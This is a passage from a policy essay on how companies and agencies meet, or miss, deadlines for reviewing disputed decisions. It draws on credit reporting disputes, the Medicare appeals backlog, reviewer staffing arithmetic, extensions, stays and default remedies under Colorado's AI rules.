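If nobody can verify the entry, the agency must delete it. A person could therefore expect to win whenever the supplier has no proof.

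The agencies made the second and third steps very quick. They built a shared electronic system, e-OSCAR, in which an employee or a computer reduces the person's letter to a short code and sometimes a line or two of text. One code conveys little more than the person's claim that the information is inaccurate. The supplier compares the disputed entry with its own computer record and, if the two match, replies that it has verified the entry.

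Suppose a man repaid a loan and has the receipt, but the bank never recorded the payment. He disputes the debt by letter, and the credit agency reduces the letter to a code and sends the code to the bank. The bank checks its own incorrect record, which still shows a debt, and verifies the entry. The agency and the bank have both met the deadline without anyone looking at the receipt.

The CFPB reported in 2012 that credit reporting agencies passed about 85 per cent of disputes to the companies that had supplied the data, but generally did not forward the documents people had sent in. The agencies changed their system the following year so that it could forward documents.

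Speed was already a problem in 1997, when a federal appeals court considered the case of Jennifer Cushman, a student in whose name somebody else had opened credit cards. TransUnion expected its clerks to investigate ten disputes an hour. The court held that a credit agency may have to look beyond the source of a disputed entry to verify it.

Disputes correct many entries. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with a researcher's help. Of these, 262 found an error that might matter to a lender, and 206 got at least one change after a dispute. The researchers also helped them prepare the disputes, so they probably did better than people who write their own letters. In a follow-up two years later, 84 of 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved still believed their report was wrong, though some of them may have been mistaken.

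People could send documents, but that did not guarantee that anyone would use them. In January 2025 Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty after the CFPB concluded that it had ignored evidence people sent in and let deleted errors return to reports. The CFPB sued Experian the same month, alleging that it accepted suppliers' answers uncritically, even improbable ones, and failed to pass on all the relevant information. Experian called the lawsuit meritless.

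Equifax was receiving about 765,000 disputes a month, which helps to explain why credit agencies automate them. If each full-time employee has 120 hours a month for the work, reviewing them all would take about 640 people at six minutes per dispute, or almost 6,400 at one hour. A 30-day limit gives a company no reason to spend an hour on each dispute if a six-minute check also satisfies the regulator.

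The default rule is weak if a disputed record can be used to verify itself. Agencies have to delete an entry when the supplier doesn't answer or can't verify it, but a supplier can verify it by consulting the same faulty record. In a landlord's case, the tenant's reviewer could ask the leasing manager whether the five violations are correct, the manager could find five violations in the system, and the reviewer could reply to the tenant on day 12, within the deadline. To prevent this, the law has to define verification as a check against a source other than the disputed record, such as the investigation letters.

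### Medicare's 90-day hearings

A company can meet a deadline by doing less work on each case. A hearing office can't cut as much work if its judges must hear the parties and write a decision, so cases wait when it has too few judges.

In traditional Medicare, a hospital or patient who loses two rounds of appeal can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The law gives the judge 90 days to decide. The number of requests rose from about 60,000 in fiscal year 2011 to more than 384,000 in fiscal year 2013, partly because hospitals were appealing the findings of outside auditors. Medicare had hired the auditors to find payments that hospitals should not have received, and paid them a share of what they recovered.

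By mid-2014 more than 800,000 appeals were waiting, and the hearing office could decide roughly 72,000 a year. At that rate, clearing the existing appeals alone would have taken 11 years. Appeals the office finished in fiscal year 2018 had taken more than three years on average.

The law did let a hospital take its case to the next level, the Medicare Appeals Council, without a hearing if the case was still undecided after 90 days. But the Council had its own backlog, so moving a late case there did not ensure a prompt decision, and the hospital would give up the chance to put its case to a judge in person.

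The American Hospital Association and several hospitals sued the health department in 2014. In December 2016, a judge ordered the department to clear the backlog in stages by the end of 2020. The department argued that it could comply only by paying large numbers of claims without checking whether they were valid. An appeals court cancelled the order in 2017 because the judge had not established that the department could comply lawfully. In November 2018, the judge set a new timetable ending in 2022, which the department met.

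The two orders had different outcomes because Congress raised the hearing office's annual budget in 2018 from about $107 million to $182 million, which paid for many more judges and staff. The department had also reduced the number of appeals by settling. From 2014 it offered hospitals 68 per cent of the disputed amount for certain claims if they dropped their appeals. About 2,000 hospitals accepted, which removed some 346,000 claims. The settlements were quick, but they paid weak and strong claims at the same rate.

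When the hearing office stopped assigning most new hospital appeals to judges in 2013, it kept assigning patients' own appeals. These were a small share of the caseload, so hearing them added little to the hospitals' wait.

The Medicare backlog suggests that a large number of requests makes a deadline harder to meet than difficult cases do. In fiscal year 2011, with about 60,000 requests, the average case already took about four months, longer than the 90-day limit. The judges could not meet that limit with 384,000 requests. Colorado's companies could face the same problem on a smaller scale if many people use the new right, and nobody knows how many will.

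### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a large company gets 1,000 requests for review a month, made up of 900 simple cases that take 4 hours each and 100 hard ones that take 20 hours each. The simple cases need 3,600 hours and the hard ones need 2,000, which is more than a third of the 5,600-hour total. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for cases, after meetings, training and leave, the company needs 47 reviewers.

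With only 34 reviewers, the company has 4,080 hours a month and is 1,520 hours short. If the reviewers still give every case the time it needs, the backlog grows by 1,520 hours each month. After three months it reaches 4,560 hours, so a new request waits about 34 days before anyone opens it. If the company meets the deadline instead, the reviewers have to cut the time per case by 27 per cent, to just under three hours for a simple case and about 14 and a half for a hard one.

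The table shows both choices for four sizes of team. It counts a month as 30 days.

| Reviewers | Hours available a month | Hours short or spare | Wait after six months, with full time for each case | Average hours per case, with no waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4,080 | 1,520 short | 67 days | 4.1 |
| 40 | 4,800 | 800 short | 30 days | 4.8 |
| 47 | 5,640 | 40 spare | None | 5.6 |
| 52 | 6,240 | 640 spare | None | 5.6 |

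The team of 40 would meet a 30-day limit for almost six months, so an inspector who visited after three months would find no breach. If the inspector checked only dates, the team of 34 could pass indefinitely by shortening each review.

Even 47 reviewers would have only 40 spare hours a month. One month with 1,100 requests would add 560 hours of work, which would take them 14 months to clear. With five more reviewers, the company could clear it within the following month. A company that staffs for its average month will therefore sometimes miss the deadline because it has hired too few people, though some people will take this as proof that 30 days is unrealistic.

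These figures assume four hours for a simple case. Reviewing the tenant's letters may take less than an hour, while a disputed mortgage may take a day. A company could estimate its own staffing needs by timing 50 reviews before the law takes effect, including the time reviewers spend obtaining documents.

AI tools could reduce the hours a review takes, but companies in Colorado may not be able to rely on them. Staney quotes the adopted rules as saying AI "may not assist" in the review, which is stricter than the October draft's ban on having AI perform it. Tools that only organise or summarise the file may still be allowed.

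When a company argues that an output did not influence its original decision, the adopted rules treat as one relevant fact whether the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent analysis, according to Staney. He writes that in 20 years in recruitment he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate, although employers tracked how fast recruiters worked. A similar test for reviewers would help to expose the team of 34, particularly as the August draft already required the company to record the times of each review.

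### Sorting requests by difficulty and urgency

A company with too few reviewers will probably start with the easiest cases, because that produces the most answers. The 34 reviewers could finish all 900 simple cases in 3,600 hours. The remaining 480 hours are enough for 24 of the 100 hard cases, so the backlog would grow by 76 each month. The company could still report that it had answered 92 per cent of requests on time. After a year 912 people would be waiting, and at 24 cases a month, someone joining the queue then would wait more than three years.

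Sorting helps only if it saves work or puts urgent cases first. Some refusals need very little review. Under the August draft, a company that refused someone because a document was missing did not have to accept the document until the person asked for a review, so many requests may consist of one licence or payslip. If the average simple case took 2 hours and 15 minutes instead of 4 hours, the 34 reviewers would have enough time for every case, including the hard ones.

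Sorting by urgency takes no extra reviewer time, but someone must decide which cases are urgent. A company given that choice may classify every loss of a home as routine, and almost everyone who asks for a review will call their own case urgent if allowed to. Health plans must accept a doctor's judgment that a case is urgent. Landlords have no equivalent of the doctor, but the date a lease ends is easy to check and hard to dispute. A company could sort its queue by the date each decision takes effect, which the August draft required it to give in its notice anyway.

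### Extensions and pauses

An extension suits an occasional hard case but doesn't solve a lack of staff. With 34 reviewers, the wait grows by about 11 days every month, so it passes 30 days in the third month and 90 days soon after the eighth. The GDPR's two extra months would give this company about five more months before it began missing the deadline.

A company can also use extensions routinely. Under the GDPR it must tell the person why it needs more time, but it can easily copy "your request is complex" into every letter. A better rule would make the company name the missing item and the date it expects to get it. The person could then check a reason such as "We are waiting for the court to confirm the outcome of your 2024 case and expect an answer by 14 March". A regulator could also look at how often a company extends. On the figures above, about 10 per cent of cases are hard, so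 a company that extends half its cases should have to explain why.

Pausing the deadline while someone collects evidence is more precise than a fixed extension. US rules on employer disability benefits do this. The plan normally has 45 days to decide an appeal and can take 45 more in special circumstances. If it needs the extension because the claimant has not supplied information, the deadline is paused from when the plan sends notice of the extension until the claimant replies.

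A company can abuse this rule by waiting until day 44 and then asking for a document it doesn't need. Colorado's August draft offers a way to prevent that. It gave the company 10 days to acknowledge the request and explain how it would handle it. If the company also had to list the evidence it needs in that acknowledgement, and could stop the clock only for items on the list, it would have to read the file early. If it later needed something unexpected, for example because a letter mentions an earlier investigation, it could ask for an extension and give its reasons.

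The 30 days should keep running while the company waits for its developer to respond. The company chose the developer and could have agreed a response time in the contract, while the tenant has no way to hurry either one. A pause to wait for a court or credit agency is easier to justify, but it needs a maximum length, because otherwise an agency that never answers would suspend the review forever.

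### Keeping what the person has during the review

A stay reduces the harm of a slow review without requiring reviewers to work faster. If the tenant can remain in her flat and go on paying rent, a decision on day 45 is inconvenient for her but not disastrous. A stay also gives a landlord who is sure that the refusal is right a reason to finish early, whereas without one the company loses nothing by taking its time.

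Public benefits have long had such protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, because a person without other income may have nothing to live on while the case continues. The Social Security Administration lets many people whose disability benefits are ending keep receiving them while they appeal, if they ask within 10 days of getting the notice.

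Those payments are provisional, so someone who loses the appeal may have to pay the money back. A debt of several months' benefits can be ruinous, and some people with good cases may decline the payments to avoid that risk. The agency can waive the debt, but if it always did so, people with hopeless cases would have a strong incentive to appeal.

A tenant who knows she will lose could likewise ask for a review to gain 45 days. The cost to the landlord is modest if she pays her rent and much higher if she doesn't, so the law could make the stay depend on continued payment. It could also exclude cases where a delay would endanger somebody, such as those involving threats against a neighbour.

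Medicare's hearings show that a stay also has to last long enough to cover the wait for a hearing. When auditors demanded money back from a hospital, the hospital could have the demand suspended during the first two rounds of appeal. After the second round, Medicare could start collecting, even though the hospital might wait years for its hearing. The hospital would get interest if it won, but it had to do without the money during the longest part of the process.

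The August draft does not specify who decides whether a stay is possible under Colorado's "where possible" wording, or how soon they must decide. The company could answer both questions in its 10-day acknowledgement, but that may be too late, because the notice of refusal could arrive up to 30 days after the decision. If a housing subsidy ends two weeks after the decision, the person may learn about it when the payment fails to arrive. US health plans must warn patients early enough to appeal and get an answer before the plan cuts short an approved course of treatment. The same rule would suit any decision that takes away something a person already has.

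### When the company misses the deadline

The strongest remedy is a default in the person's favour, under which a company that misses the deadline has to grant whatever it refused. In the earlier example, 90 of the 260 people who asked for review, or about 35 per cent, had been wrongly refused. The company with 34 reviewers can decide about 729 of its 1,000 requests a month, so once its queue reaches the deadline, about 271 people a month would win by default. If the same share applies to them, roughly 95 had been wrongly refused, and the other 176 would be wrongly approved. A default would therefore do less harm than letting the refusals stand only if a wrong refusal is at least 1.9 times as bad as a wrong approval.

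That calculation treats the number of late cases as fixed, but a default is meant to make the company hire enough reviewers. If a reviewer costs $8,000 a month, the 13 extra reviewers cost $104,000 a month, or about $380 for each default they prevent. A mortgage lender would pay that. A shop might decide it is cheaper to issue some store cards with a $500 limit, which would not be a terrible result.

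If people win by default when a company misses the deadline, they can exploit the rule by sending more requests than the company can handle. In credit reporting, some credit repair firms charge customers to dispute every negative entry, true or false, hoping that whoever supplied the information will fail to answer in time. The law lets credit reporting agencies reject frivolous disputes, but they must tell the person within five business days and give reasons. An agency that uses this power too freely will also reject disputes from honest people whose letters were poorly written.

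Some requests can't sensibly be granted just because a deadline was missed. An employer with one vacancy can't give it to four applicants because it answered them all late, and a health insurer should not have to pay for a dangerous treatment because a file was lost. Medicare Advantage has a better rule for such cases. A plan that misses its deadline must send the case to the outside reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. The plan loses control over the decision, but someone still looks at the evidence. This works only while the outside reviewer has spare capacity, as the hospitals discovered at the Medicare Appeals Council.

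Employer health plans are subject to another kind of default. If a plan commits more than a minor breach of the appeal rules, the patient can usually go to court without finishing the internal appeal, and the court doesn't have to defer to the plan's refusal. This is a threat to an insurer that expects lawsuits over expensive treatment. A similar rule would do little for a tenant in Colorado, who can't sue under the act.

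For most adverse decisions, the best combination is to pause the decision during review if it would take away something the person already has, and to transfer the case automatically to an outside reviewer if the company misses the deadline. Deciding in the person's favour when the company is late suits cases where the company can easily reverse a mistake, such as those over a small credit limit or a suspended account. It also suits the narrower question of whether a disputed fact is true, as in credit reporting, provided that rereading the entry doesn't count as verifying the fact.

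### Cases that need longer and cases that can't wait

A hard case that needs 20 hours of review is only two and a half days of work. If it takes more than 30 days, usually the case is waiting in a queue or the reviewer is waiting for somebody else. More staff will shorten the queue, but not the wait for other people.

A few kinds of cases do depend on other people. A credit agency may take up to 45 days to correct a record. A disputed medical decision may require an examination by a specialist who has no appointments available for six weeks. A claim that a score is discriminatory may require comparing hundreds of files, and a suspected malfunction may require the developer to test the system, repair it and run it again.

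The last two need not delay the person's own case. In the second version of the tenant's case, with correct data and a senseless score, the August draft had the company audit the system before examining her evidence, but the company could reverse that order. A reviewer can read two years of rent records in an afternoon and decide on the lease, while the developer spends two months looking for the fault. The audit would still matter for everyone else with a wrong score. With this change, the cases that need more than 30 days are mainly those in which a missing outside record or examination could decide the result.

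Other people can't wait even 30 days. The clearest case is a patient who needs urgent treatment, and health plans already have to answer within 72 hours. A courier whose account a platform has closed loses income every day, so even the Platform Work Directive's two-week deadline may cost them half a month's earnings. Someone whose benefits have stopped may be unable to buy food. For the courier and the benefit claimant, a stay of the decision or a provisional payment can make the case no longer urgent.

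Applicants don't yet have what they applied for, so a stay would have to keep the opportunity open. A landlord who holds a $1,500-a-month flat for a 45-day review loses $2,250 and will understandably object. Holding it for three days costs him $150. He could therefore offer rejected applicants a check within three days, limited to documents they already have, before he lets the flat to somebody else. A full review could follow for anyone who still wants the record corrected before their next application.

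Three days would be too little time to test the score or obtain a court file, and a rushed reviewer might rely on the score even more. But many applicants would not need longer. Mary Louis already had references from two landlords covering 16 years of rent, and a leasing manager with the power to overrule the score could have read them the same day.
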